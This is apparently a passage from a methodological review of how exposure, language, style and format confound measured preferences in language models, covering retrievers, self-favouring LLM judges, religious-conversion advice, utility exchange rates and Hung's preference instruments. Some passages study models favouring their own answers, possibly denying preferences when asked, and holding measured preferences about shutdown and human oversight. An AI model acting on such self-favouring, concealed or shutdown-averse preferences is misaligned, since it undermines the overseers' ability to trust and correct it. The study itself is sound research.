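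The most useful result may be the comparison of MLRS with exposure, made before the correction. MLRS closely matches exposure, which is good reason to doubt the raw evidence for an English preference even if DeLP is the wrong replacement.

The success of DELTA, the search method Park and colleagues built after this analysis, adds little support for DeLP. With Qwen3, DELTA reaches an average accuracy of 62.7 on questions in the seven languages other than English, while plain translation into English reaches 58.8. But DELTA's formula does not use DeLP scores. It relies on GPT-4o mini's cultural labels and hand-set thresholds. DELTA also includes the English translation in every query, so if the evidence is mostly in English and local names help to find it, DELTA should do well whether or not retrievers prefer the language of the question.

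## Holding structural factors fixed by design

A regression can remove only the factors that researchers thought to measure, and the result depends on the formula they chose. An experiment can avoid both problems by changing one property and keeping everything else the same. AdapAlpaca does this for length by comparing answers of similar length, and the studies that edited training corpora did it for exposure. To test the effect of language, researchers usually translate a document and check whether the system treats the translation differently.

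### Translating only the cited document

Ki and colleagues start with 270 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Each question comes with an average of 3.5 relevant English documents. OpenAI's o3 model writes a short report on each question and ends every sentence with the number of the document that supports it.

Models often cite the wrong source, so the researchers check each citation. Three other models each pick the document that best supports the sentence, and at least two must agree with o3. A classifier then checks that the sentence follows from the document. This leaves 792 statements, each with one verified source.

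In the test, a model receives the question, the documents and one statement, followed by an opening bracket where the cited document's number belongs. It passes if it gives the correct number the highest probability. The researchers then use Google Translate to translate the cited document into each of eight languages, keeping its position, the other documents and the question the same.

The table shows the percentage of correct citations for five of the nine languages.

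| Model | English | French | Korean | Bengali | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 67.4 | 62.9 | 61.7 | 56.6 | 53.0 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 62.6 | 48.4 | 49.7 | 41.3 | 30.4 |
| Aya23 8B | 60.0 | 48.5 | 42.2 | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Qwen-3 14B | 83.0 | 76.0 | 70.3 | 65.4 | 54.7 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 86.2 | 79.0 | 77.5 | 77.9 | 74.0 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 85.9 | 77.4 | 69.2 | 68.8 | 67.3 |

Accuracy falls in all 48 combinations of model and language, by 13 points on average, and the drop is statistically significant in all but one (Llama-3.1 8B in French). The drop is largest when the cited document is in the middle of the list.

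The pool of documents can't explain this result, because every version of the test offers the same content. But the question and the statement are in English, and o3 wrote the statement from the English document, so the statement probably shares many words with that document. The test could therefore be measuring an advantage for documents in the question's language, whatever that language is.

### Questions in other languages

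To separate these explanations, Ki and colleagues translated the questions and had o3 write new reports from the translated documents. They then tested all four combinations in which the cited document and the other documents were each in English or the question's language.

In 28 of the 48 combinations, accuracy was highest when the cited document was in the question's language and the others were in English. By chance, each of the four arrangements would rank first in about 12 combinations. The cited document is also the only one in its language in this arrangement, which may help the model find it.

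The fairest comparison is with the all-English arrangement, which differs only in the language of the cited document. According to the paper's detailed results, putting that document into the question's language raised accuracy in 38 of the 48 combinations, by 3 points on average. English documents led by 13 points on English questions, so matching the question's language can't be their only advantage.

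Suppose that a document gains one advantage from being in the same language as the question and another from being in English, and that the two add up. For English questions, both advantages favour the English document, so their sum is 13 points. For other questions, they favour different documents, so their difference is 3 points. Matching the question's language would then be worth about 8 points and being in English about 5. These figures are approximate because the two experiments use different statements.

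The balance also varies by model. For Llama-3.3 70B, the largest of the six, matching the question's language raised accuracy by only 0.2 points on average, and the model was most accurate in six of the eight languages when the cited document was in English.

### Preference or weaker reading

Weak reading ability in a language could produce the same gaps as a preference for English, and the results partly support this explanation. Aya23 loses most in Bengali and Swahili, which it does not officially support. But official support does not reliably indicate reading ability. The Qwen-3 models officially support all eight languages, yet they lose 28 and 32 points in Swahili.

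Another, more informative experiment in the paper keeps the question in English but puts all the documents in the same foreign language. A model can no longer choose an English document over a foreign one, so any remaining errors must have another cause. For Llama-3.3 70B, accuracy in Swahili rises from 67.3% to 76.3%, which closes about half of the gap with English.

The table shows how far accuracy falls below the English result, averaged over the eight languages.

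| Model | Gap when the other documents are in English | Gap when all documents are in the same foreign language |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 7.7 | 6.0 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 16.5 | 12.3 |
| Aya23 8B | 19.1 | 12.5 |
| Qwen-3 14B | 12.4 | 9.2 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 8.8 | 6.0 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 14.1 | 8.0 |

About two thirds of the average gap remains when there are no English documents to choose, so a preference for English documents can't explain it. Weaker reading, translation errors and the loss of shared wording are better explanations, though Ki and colleagues take the remaining gap as a sign that the English preference persists. The other third may reflect a preference, although a model that reads English better may also be better at detecting a partial match between the statement and the wrong English document.

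Aya23's accuracy in Swahili was 22.4%, below the roughly 29% expected from random guessing among an average of 3.5 documents. The test counts an answer as wrong if the model's most probable next token isn't a document number, so accuracy can fall below chance even if the model doesn't actively avoid Swahili documents. When the researchers allowed only valid numbers, accuracy rose to 47.2% in Swahili and 81.7% in English. Swahili accuracy was then above chance, but the gap between the languages hardly changed.

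Restricting the answer to valid numbers, as that check does, should never lower accuracy, because a correct number that is the most probable token overall is also the most probable valid number. Yet Llama-3.3 70B's accuracy in English fell from 85.9% to 51.0%. Something else must have changed between the two tests, which makes their figures hard to compare.

### How much the translation matters

Translating a document can introduce errors, replace names and lose details that the statement relies on. Ki and colleagues scored every translation with an automatic quality measure and found almost no correlation between a document's score and the model's accuracy on it. The strongest correlation in any of the 48 combinations was −0.08.

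They also repeated the main experiment with a second translator, TowerInstruct. English remained ahead in every combination, which they take as further evidence that translation isn't responsible for the gap. But many of the gaps grew much larger: for Llama-3.3 70B, from 8.5 to 20.2 points in French and from 18.6 to 64.8 in Arabic. Only the translator had changed, so translation has a strong effect on accuracy. The average quality score of the French documents fell only from 0.566 to 0.548, which suggests that the score misses much of what matters for this task. The near-zero correlations are therefore weak evidence that translation is harmless.

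An experiment with documents originally written in the eight languages supports the same conclusion. It used questions and documents from MIRACL, a multilingual benchmark based on Wikipedia. This time the researchers translated the cited document into English and left the rest in the question's language. Accuracy was higher with the original document in all 48 combinations, by 11 points on average. In the matching arrangement of the earlier experiment, the English document was the original, and accuracy was on average only 1.5 points higher with its translation into the question's language.

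The benchmarks differ in other ways, including the number of documents per question, but the contrast suggests that original text is easier for models to cite than a translation, whatever the language of the original. All the originals in the main experiment are in English, so some of the 13-point gap probably comes from the difference between originals and translations.

### An irrelevant English document

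Ki and colleagues also tested language against relevance. They gave the models 231 English questions from MIRACL, each with one relevant document and one that people had marked as irrelevant. The irrelevant documents are often on a related topic. For example, the irrelevant document for a question about the length of the Omo River describes the rivers that flow into it but doesn't give its length.

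With both documents in English, the six models cited the relevant one 90% of the time on average. This fell to 86% when only the relevant document was in a foreign language, and rose to 94% when only the irrelevant one was. The fall occurred in 41 of the 48 combinations of model and language, although the paper describes it as consistent. Llama-3.1 8B was slightly more accurate when the relevant document was in Korean, Russian or Swahili.

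The paper's figures show that relevance influences citations more than language does, although the paper concludes the opposite. If language mattered more, models would usually cite the irrelevant English document over the relevant foreign-language one, and accuracy would drop below 50%. The lowest accuracy is 56.7%, for Aya23 in Swahili, and Llama-3.3 70B never falls below 92%. Language does still lead models to cite some irrelevant documents.

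### Retrievers and generators

The English advantage in these experiments need not conflict with the DeLP result, in which the preference for English largely disappears. DeLP measures a retriever's preference, while Ki and colleagues study how a generator uses documents it has already received. Park and colleagues acknowledge that a preference in the generator may remain after their correction. Correcting one component would not correct the other, so a generator could still cite English too often even if its retriever treated all languages equally.

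The two kinds of study agree more closely on documents in the question's language. Retrievers ranked these documents far higher than documents in other languages in Sharma and colleagues' balanced collection, and most of the generators tested by Ki and colleagues cited them more accurately. The evidence that English has a separate advantage is stronger for generators than for retrievers, although much of that advantage may come from generators reading English better.

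### The same passages with an English question

Park and colleagues argue that translating questions into English helps because the evidence is in English, not because generators work better in English. One of their own experiments makes this harder to believe. They retrieved passages once and then changed only the question that the generator read. Accuracy averaged 63.1 over seven languages with the original question, and 71.6 when they added an English version. Better retrieval can't explain this 8.5-point gain, because the passages were identical.

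The gain doesn't prove that the generator prefers English either. Adding page titles, alternative names or a hint about the region, without the English version of the question, raised accuracy to about 68. These cues contain some English, but they also add new information. They may suggest a particular answer, though not always the right one, as "Syngman Rhee" in the Korean War example shows. Repeating the question might also help in any language. Adding a paraphrase in the original language would show how much of the gain depends on English.

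Scoring is another possible explanation. An English question might lead the generator to answer in English or to give a name in two scripts. Its answer would then contain more of the three-character sequences in an English reference.

The scores suggest that the answers and references were already in English. With the original question, all seven languages score between 62.5 and 63.7, while Qwen3's scores for the same languages in the main experiment ranged from 37.5 to 63.8. Such even scores would be surprising if the system answered in seven languages and the researchers compared each answer with a reference in that language. If the answers were already in English, a change in their language can't explain much of the gain. Publishing the raw answers would show which language they were in.

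The experiment therefore shows that the wording of the question affects the generator directly, so where the evidence is stored can't fully explain why English translation helps. The experiment doesn't show how much of the effect comes from English itself.

### Judges that favour their own answers

The same problem arises when a language model judges answers that include its own. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) found that GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Llama 2 favoured their own summaries over those by people and other models. This self-preference was stronger in models that were better at recognising their own text. But a model that writes the best answers should choose them, so how often it picks its own reflects quality as well as any favouritism.

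Tasks with verifiable answers help to separate the two. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had eleven judges compare their own answers with those of seven other models on maths problems, multiple-choice questions and programming tasks. They then looked at pairs in which exactly one answer was correct.

Most self-preference in strong models was justified. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own maths answer in such a pair, that answer was correct about 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own in 86% of cases. Both figures can be true because the model is rarely wrong. Suppose it is right in 965 of 1,000 pairs and wrong in 35, and it chooses its own answer in all 965 and in 30 of the 35. It then chooses its own answer 995 times and is correct in 965 of them (97%), even though it chooses its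 own answer in 30 of the 35 pairs where it is wrong (86%).

Summaries and advice have no single correct answer, so researchers need another standard of quality. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, use the majority verdict of three other models as a "gold judgment". Their DBG score is the win rate that a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate those answers get in the gold judgments. When Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct compared its own answers with those of a Llama model of similar size, it gave its own a win rate of 52.3%, against 54.5% in the gold judgments, for a DBG score of −2.2. The model therefore rated its own answers slightly lower than the gold judgments did, although its 52.3% win rate alone would have suggested a slight self-preference.

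The gold judgments only estimate quality. In a check on 100 pairs, the stronger of two models got 66% of the wins under the gold judgments and 63% under human judgments, but the two sets of judgments agreed on only 74 pairs. Independent judgments with those win rates would agree on about 54. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in a win rate, but any bias that the three models share would remain.

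A high DBG score can also reflect poor judgement rather than favouritism. If a weak model should win 8% of comparisons but picks winners at random, it will choose its own answers 50% of the time and score 42. *Beyond the Surface* reports a score of 41.7 for Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, the smallest model in its comparison, and 2.1 for the 14-billion-parameter version. The small model may favour its own answers, or it may be unable to tell good answers from bad ones.

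### Replacing the judge's own mistake

A similar doubt applies to the 86% figure for Qwen2.5-72B. A model that got a problem wrong may fail to recognise the right solution even when another model wrote the wrong one. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, test this by replacing the judge's own wrong answer with another model's, while keeping the problem and the correct answer the same. How much more often the judge votes for its own wrong answer than for the other model's is a better measure of self-preference.

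The table gives the average probability, in percent, of a vote for the worse answer. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 86%, which comes from counting verdicts. The third column is the second minus the fourth. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Judge and task | Judge's own answer | Another model's answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, maths | 54.1 | 34.1 | +20.0 |
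| Llama-3.1 8B, maths | 32.9 | 37.6 | −4.7 |
| Llama-3.3 70B, MMLU | 65.4 | 42.1 | +23.3 |
| Llama-3.2 3B, MMLU | 18.7 | 31.3 | −12.6 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2 | 67.0 | −17.8 |

All five judges would seem to favour themselves at least some of the time without the control, but only Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3 70B do with it. The Qwen result is based on just 20 of the judge's mistakes, but the difference is statistically significant.

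Across all their experiments, Roytburg and colleagues attribute an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference to poor evaluation and 10.4% to favouritism. The results differ widely between models. On the maths problems, measured self-preference falls by an average of 98.8%, but this includes reductions of more than 100% for judges that favoured the other model's mistakes. For Qwen2.5-72B, the reduction is 63%, so more than a third of its original score remains.

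The replacement answer may also differ from the original in ways other than authorship. A judge may repeat an error it made when solving a problem, and so find its own wrong answer more convincing than a different wrong answer. Roytburg and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only replacements with the same wrong answer, and the results were similar though less precise. Matching is harder for summaries, because two summaries may both lose to a third even when one is much better than the other. Such a difference in quality could be why GPT-4 appears to favour other models' summaries over its own.

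### Style, labels and familiarity

The remaining self-preference could arise because a judge favors a style that its own answers naturally have. *Beyond the Surface* tests this by having another model rewrite both answers in the same style. When that style was "attractive", the DBG score of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2. Chen and colleagues report that the rewriting hardly changed the meaning, so style seems to account for much of this model's score.

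*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) avoids differences in style by having ten models judge sets of story requirements that they or other models selected from a shared list. No model writes any of the text, so the judges can't respond to their own phrasing. When the judges don't know who made each selection, self-preference disappears, and a small bias against their own selections remains after controlling for quality and each judge's strictness.

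The researchers then match selections for quality and label each one as the judge's own or another model's. Judges give higher scores to selections labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as another model's, even when the label is false. Only the label changes, so this is clear evidence that judges respond to stated authorship. It also shows that a judge can have this bias without being able to recognise its own work.

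*Who Judges Matters* (2026) tests whether judges favour answers from other models in their own family. Judges never score their own answers. The researchers record the probability that the judge assigns to each answer's words, then check how much the family preference changes when they add this measure to their regression. If the preference shrinks, familiar wording may explain part of it. But familiarity could be the reason a judge favours models in its family, which would make it a mediator rather than a confound.

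## Does training exposure distort a preference or produce it?

When a judge model finds its own model family's wording familiar, that familiarity comes from training. Whether to subtract its effect depends on what counts as the model's own preference, a question with two answers in the literature.

On one view, a preference is an artefact if training frequency explains it. Suppose a model recommends a famous brand over an equally good obscure one only because the famous name occurred more often in its training data. The name's frequency has nothing to do with the product's quality, and a developer could reverse the recommendation by repeating the other name, without adding any information about either brand. *Utility Engineering* relies on this view when it contrasts coherent values with "simply parroting training biases".

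The opposing view is that all of a model's tendencies come from training. A language model starts with random weights and prefers nothing until training adjusts them, so removing everything training contributed would remove the preference too. People also tend to like the food they grew up with, and that taste is still their own.

The two views conflict less than they seem to, because training can affect a choice in different ways. A model may favour a name because it is frequent, or because the model learned from many texts that people value the thing named. Reversing the question helps separate these cases. A model that values A over B should pick B when asked which to give up, whereas a model that favours A because its name is familiar may pick A both times. Some reward models behaved in the second way, giving common words higher scores even as answers to a question about the "worst" thing.

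### What DeLP counts as intrinsic

Park and colleagues call the residual of their regression the retriever's "intrinsic" or "genuine" preference. The regression has no predictor for training exposure, and they attribute the relatively strong English and Chinese signals that remain to the encoders' training data, which for BGE-m3 was 43.9% English and 20.5% Chinese. In practice, they treat the effect of the benchmark's documents as a distortion and the effect of the training data as part of the preference. This is consistent, but "intrinsic" then means only that the retriever already had the tendency when the test began.

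The training mix also explains the scores poorly. BGE-m3 was trained on twice as much English as Chinese, yet for questions in other languages, Chinese documents have a slightly higher average DeLP than English ones, and only because of the correction. Japanese documents score almost as high, but Park and colleagues give no training share for Japanese. The training shares they do give are for only one of the three encoders whose scores were averaged.

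### One retriever and three questions

The dispute over "intrinsic" is easier to handle once a researcher says what the score is for. Suppose that in the earlier collection of 80 English and 20 Korean documents, all equally relevant, training has made each English document 1.5 times as likely to rank first as each Korean one.

The operator of a search service wants to know what users will see. An English document will rank first in 86% of searches, since 80 × 1.5 / (80 × 1.5 + 20) = 0.86. The operator should leave the effects of the collection and of training in the score, because users will experience both. The operator should still remove features that exist only in the test, such as gold labels that cover only English Wikipedia, or questions that are more American than the users' own.

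A developer who wants to use the retriever with other collections needs to know how it ranks documents when both languages are equally available. With 50 documents in each language, English ranks first 60% of the time. Measuring this requires controlling for each language's share of the pool and, in a real collection, for differences in relevance, length and subject. Parallel documents control for most of these factors. The measurement should still include the effect of training exposure, because that effect will be present in every collection the retriever searches.

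A researcher who wants to know why the retriever favours English has to remove the effect of training exposure as well, by training a second retriever on equal amounts of both languages. If the second retriever ranks English first 50% of the time, the training mix accounts for the whole preference. If it does so 55% of the time, something else contributes, such as how the model splits text into tokens.

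| Question | Collection | Training | English ranked first (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What will users see? | 80 English, 20 Korean | Unchanged | 86 |
| What happens when both are equally available? | 50 of each | Unchanged | 60 |
| What would happen after balanced training? | 50 of each | Balanced | 50, if the training mix is the only cause |

Confusing these questions leads to the wrong remedy. Adding 60 Korean documents to the original collection would lower the English figure from 86% to 60%, while retraining the retriever without changing the collection would lower it only to 80%.

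The question about balanced training is the hardest to answer, partly because training is expensive and partly because "balanced" could mean equal numbers of words, equal numbers of documents or equal coverage of the same subjects. The choice can matter. Yao and colleagues removed the imbalance in dative sentences in two ways, and the preferences that remained differed in strength. A regression on training counts can't replace retraining, because frequent items differ from rare ones in other ways, as the OLMo study of popularity showed.

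### Advice on changing religion

Claims about a model's values usually concern what it favours when other things are equal. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models treat religious conversions evenly. A simulated user says they have belonged to one religion all their life but feel drawn to another, and asks for the model's thoughts. The study used all 182 ordered pairs of 14 religions, counting atheism and agnosticism as religions, and 20 models answered once for each pair. GPT 5.4 then rated all 3,640 answers from 1 (strongly discouraging) to 7 (strongly encouraging). On a sample of 28 answers, its ratings agreed closely with those of six people.

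A religion's score is its average rating when users want to join it minus its average rating when they want to leave it. A model that encourages every change raises both averages, so this tendency cancels out. All 20 models favoured Catholicism and disfavoured Jehovah's Witnesses on this measure. The Bahá'í and Sikh religions also scored well on average, while atheism and agnosticism scored badly. Buddhism's average was close to zero, but only because the models disagreed. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured it, while GPT 5.4 and Grok 4.20 disfavoured it.

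The study does not control for training exposure or cultural salience. But its ranking makes it unlikely that preference simply tracks how often a religion appears in the training data, since the Bahá'í religion and Jehovah's Witnesses are both small and ended up near opposite ends. What the training texts say about each religion is a more plausible explanation. In the published examples, models warn people drawn to Jehovah's Witnesses that the group shuns members who leave. Such a warning may be accurate and useful, in which case equal treatment would require a model to omit it or invent a matching one for Catholicism. Israelsen and colleagues decline to call the asymmetries bias, and mention real differences between religions, such as the commitment each demands and its openness to new members.

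A check of the wording covered only three models and four religions. In the reworded prompts, the user had already decided instead of feeling drawn, had never been very religious, or had a supportive family. The scores changed, but each religion stayed in its own region of the graph. Three of the four, Catholicism, Jehovah's Witnesses and atheism, lie at the extremes of the overall ranking, so the check provides little evidence about the order of the religions in between.

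Israelsen and colleagues suspect that much of the pattern comes from post-training, the later stage in which developers adjust a model's behaviour. The choice of model accounts for about 36% of the variation in ratings, which they think pre-training alone is unlikely to produce. But 14.8 percentage points of that reflect how encouraging the models are overall, whatever the religion. Only the other 21.1 points reflect differences in how models treat particular religions, and those could come from either stage, because developers also use different pre-training data.

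### The price of a life in two countries

*Utility Engineering* makes a bolder claim, that large models have coherent values that cover even the worth of human lives. From forced choices between outcomes, it estimates the utility of saving various numbers of people in each country, then fits a curve for each country:

utility = a × ln(number of lives) + b

If we count outcomes with equal utilities as worth the same, GPT-4o would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, and about ten Christian lives for one atheist life.

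The logarithm can turn a small difference in utility into a large exchange rate. If two countries have the same a, the rate is e raised to the power of (difference in b) / a. With a difference of 1.15, the rate is 10 to 1 if a is 0.5 and 100 to 1 if a is 0.25. A model that responds weakly to the number of lives will therefore appear to value lives in different countries very unequally. The logarithm would also magnify a small fixed bonus for a familiar country name. Zhou and Ackerman estimated similar utilities for religions, animal species and countries, and checked that utility rises with the number saved within each group. This check would detect a model that ignores the numbers, but not one that responds to them weakly.

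The main evidence that these preferences are values and not just biases is their coherence, which rules out random answers but not a structural cause. The largest models almost never prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and a single utility for each outcome predicts most of their choices. A model that always chose the more frequent name would also be perfectly coherent, because each name has a single frequency and ranking by it can never produce a cycle. A utility function would fit that model's choices exactly.

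*Utility Engineering* also finds that the utilities of different models become more alike as the models become more capable, and suggests overlapping pre-training data as the likely reason. This explanation fits the view that training produces values, but it is harder to reconcile with the contrast between values and training biases. The experiments don't control for training exposure or salience.

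The researchers controlled for wording. Besides swapping the options, they translated the questions into six other languages, changed the phrasing, formatting and labels, and inserted unrelated software text. The utilities correlated strongly across all these versions.

### Indifference and forced choice

In a direct reply, *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same 11 countries on a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle. GPT-4o chose the middle in every comparison. On a four-point scale without a midpoint, it again favoured some countries over others.

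A forced choice may therefore measure how the model breaks ties. If GPT-4o is indifferent between two countries, even a slight effect of familiarity could decide the answer, and the exchange-rate formula would then magnify that effect. *Utility Engineering* reports that when GPT-4o has no clear preference between two outcomes, it tends to answer "A" regardless of their order, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tends to answer "B". Averaging over both orders turns this position bias into a 50:50 split, but it would not remove a bias toward the more familiar country.

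The reply does not settle the matter, because post-training may have taught the model to answer "No preference". Developers have good reason to train a model to state that all lives are equal, and *Utility Engineering* acknowledges that GPT-4o may deny its preferences when asked outright. Comparing unequal numbers of people would be a sharper test, because a model that values lives equally should choose ten people in one country over one person in another and has no reason to use the midpoint.

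### Why a stable preference can have a structural cause

Stability across prompts shows that a result doesn't depend on one particular wording, but it reveals almost nothing about factors that stay the same in every version. For example, rewording a question about Japan doesn't change how often "Japan" occurred in the training data, so an effect of that frequency will remain in every paraphrase. Translation is a somewhat stronger check because it changes the spelling of the names and thus their frequency, but a country that is prominent in English text may also be prominent in French and Korean text.

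A high overall correlation can also hide instability in important parts of a ranking. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn et al., 2026) gave five models the same choices while they wrote a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, or had no writing task. Across 50 outcomes, the rankings in different contexts had an average correlation of 0.96, yet 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. For outcomes about human life in different regions, the correlation between the two least similar contexts averaged only 0.71. The overall correlation can stay high because a list that runs from nuclear war to a gift of one dollar keeps its general order even if several regions trade places.

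Trhlik and colleagues also report that exchange rates vary by a factor of 2.47 between contexts for the median pair of outcomes. This factor can't be applied directly to the ten-to-one figures in *Utility Engineering*, because their rate is the ratio of two utilities measured from "no change", whereas *Utility Engineering* compares numbers of lives. The factor is also the largest of five ratios divided by the smallest, so random error alone would make it greater than 1.

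### Why an unstable preference may not have one

The writing task affected Llama 3.3 70B's choices more often than the wording of the question did. When the model compared 15 countries on traits such as culture and democracy, its choices differed significantly between writing tasks in 37% of tests. Paraphrasing the question produced a significant difference in 10% of tests, and changing the randomness setting did so in 5%, about what chance alone would produce.

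Relative to its own average, each of the five models favoured the Global North (broadly, the richer countries) more when it had no writing task, and the Global South more when writing a video blog script. Trhlik and colleagues suggest that models absorb different attitudes from different kinds of training text, and that the task determines which attitudes shape the answer. In that case, training exposure would be the source of the instability. They leave open the possibility that the model is instead inferring what the user expects to read. A person might also praise different countries in a school essay and on Reddit without being confused. The shifts therefore show that context affects the preference, but not that frequency, fame or any other structural factor created the original ranking.

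The format of a question can have large effects too. Khan and colleagues gave five models opinion-survey questions and either reversed the order of the answer options or changed whether the model replied with a label or the full text. These changes often shifted a model's average answer by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. A survey this sensitive can't reliably place a model near one country or another. The cause may simply be a tendency to choose options near the top of a list, which has nothing to do with how often any culture appeared in training.

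Exposure can also occur within the prompt. Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Reading Too Much into Context*, asked five open models to choose the cheapest product that met a list of requirements, so that each task had one right answer. The models first read a review of features that were not on the list, such as packaging.

| Product reviewed | Change in probability of the wrong product after praise (points) | After criticism (points) |
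|---|---|---|
| Right product | +0.2 | +2.4 |
| Wrong product | +19.2 | +17.1 |

A review of the wrong product made the models much more likely to choose it, even when the review was critical. The reward models' bonus for common words is similar, in that being mentioned matters far more than being praised. Reviews of the right product had little effect, perhaps because the models already chose it about nine times in ten. Because the researchers controlled the reviews, the result is clear evidence that exposure in a prompt can cause a choice, but it doesn't show that repeated exposure in training works the same way.

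In other tasks, Zheng and colleagues asked models to choose between a cautious action and a less cautious one. GPT-5.6 Sol chose the less cautious action about half the time without extra text, and less than 1% of the time after reading accounts of failures elsewhere. If a researcher varied the background text between runs, the model would seem erratic, although the variation has a systematic cause. Correcting for training frequency would not remove that cause, because it is in the prompt.

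### Five ways of asking for the same preference

Studies of AI preferences usually differ in their models, outcomes and methods of asking, so it is hard to tell why they disagree. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) kept the models and outcomes the same and varied only the method. The 15 outcomes include shutdown, loss of memory between conversations and human oversight. Of the five methods, the first is a forced choice and the second asks the model to predict its own choice. The third and fourth offer points with a rising penalty, described in numbers or in words, and record when the model stops collecting them. The fifth asks directly how much of one outcome is worth another.

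Each instrument was used five times per outcome. Hung put the scores on a common scale and divided their variation into parts.

| Source of variation | Share (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordering of outcomes common to all models and instruments | 17.9 |
| Changes with the instrument that all models share | 29.7 |
| A model's own ordering that holds across instruments | 2.7 |
| A model's own ordering that changes with the instrument | 18.6 |
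| Differences between repeats | 31.1 |

Most of the variation between models' orderings changes with the instrument (87.6%, calculated from the unrounded values of 18.6 and 21.3). Imprecise measurement would produce some of this even if the instruments agreed perfectly. In simulated data with no instrument effect, the figure averaged 27.8% and exceeded 36.5% in only one run in twenty, so the real figure is far higher than imprecision can explain.

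Hung calculates that a new set of five instruments would reproduce only about 35% of the variation in a model's measured profile, and that reaching 80% would take about 38 instruments. Repeating the same questions helps much less than adding instruments. The five instruments are also less varied than they look. Forced choice and self-prediction correlate at 0.99, and the numerical and verbal versions of the point-collecting test correlate at 0.86. Forced choice has almost no correlation with the numerical version and a correlation of −0.29 with the verbal version, though Hung can't fully exclude the possibility that the verbal version's scale was reversed.

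Human oversight is the main exception. Differences between models on this outcome were largely the same across instruments, with a reliability of 0.894 out of 1. For weight deletion, memory, reduced computing power and leaving a distressing conversation, the instruments could not distinguish the models at all. These results cover only five models, because Claude, Llama and Hermes gave too many unscorable answers.

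The 87.6% covers only differences between models, so it excludes anything they have in common. The ordering that all models and instruments share accounts for 17.9% of the variation, nearly seven times as much as the stable differences between models. If overlapping training data gave every model the same preference, that preference would appear in the shared ordering. The instruments would then agree closely even though training exposure had caused the preference.

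One comparison in the study comes close to holding pre-training exposure fixed, because different companies post-trained Hermes and Llama 3.1 70B from the same base weights. If pre-training determined their preferences, the two models should order the outcomes similarly, but their profiles correlate at only 0.05. The Hermes data are too poor to attribute this difference to post-training. Only 37% of Hermes's answers were usable, partly because a length limit cut off a third of its responses, and its profile doesn't correlate above 0.26 with any other model's. Hung proposes raising the limit and running the pair again.
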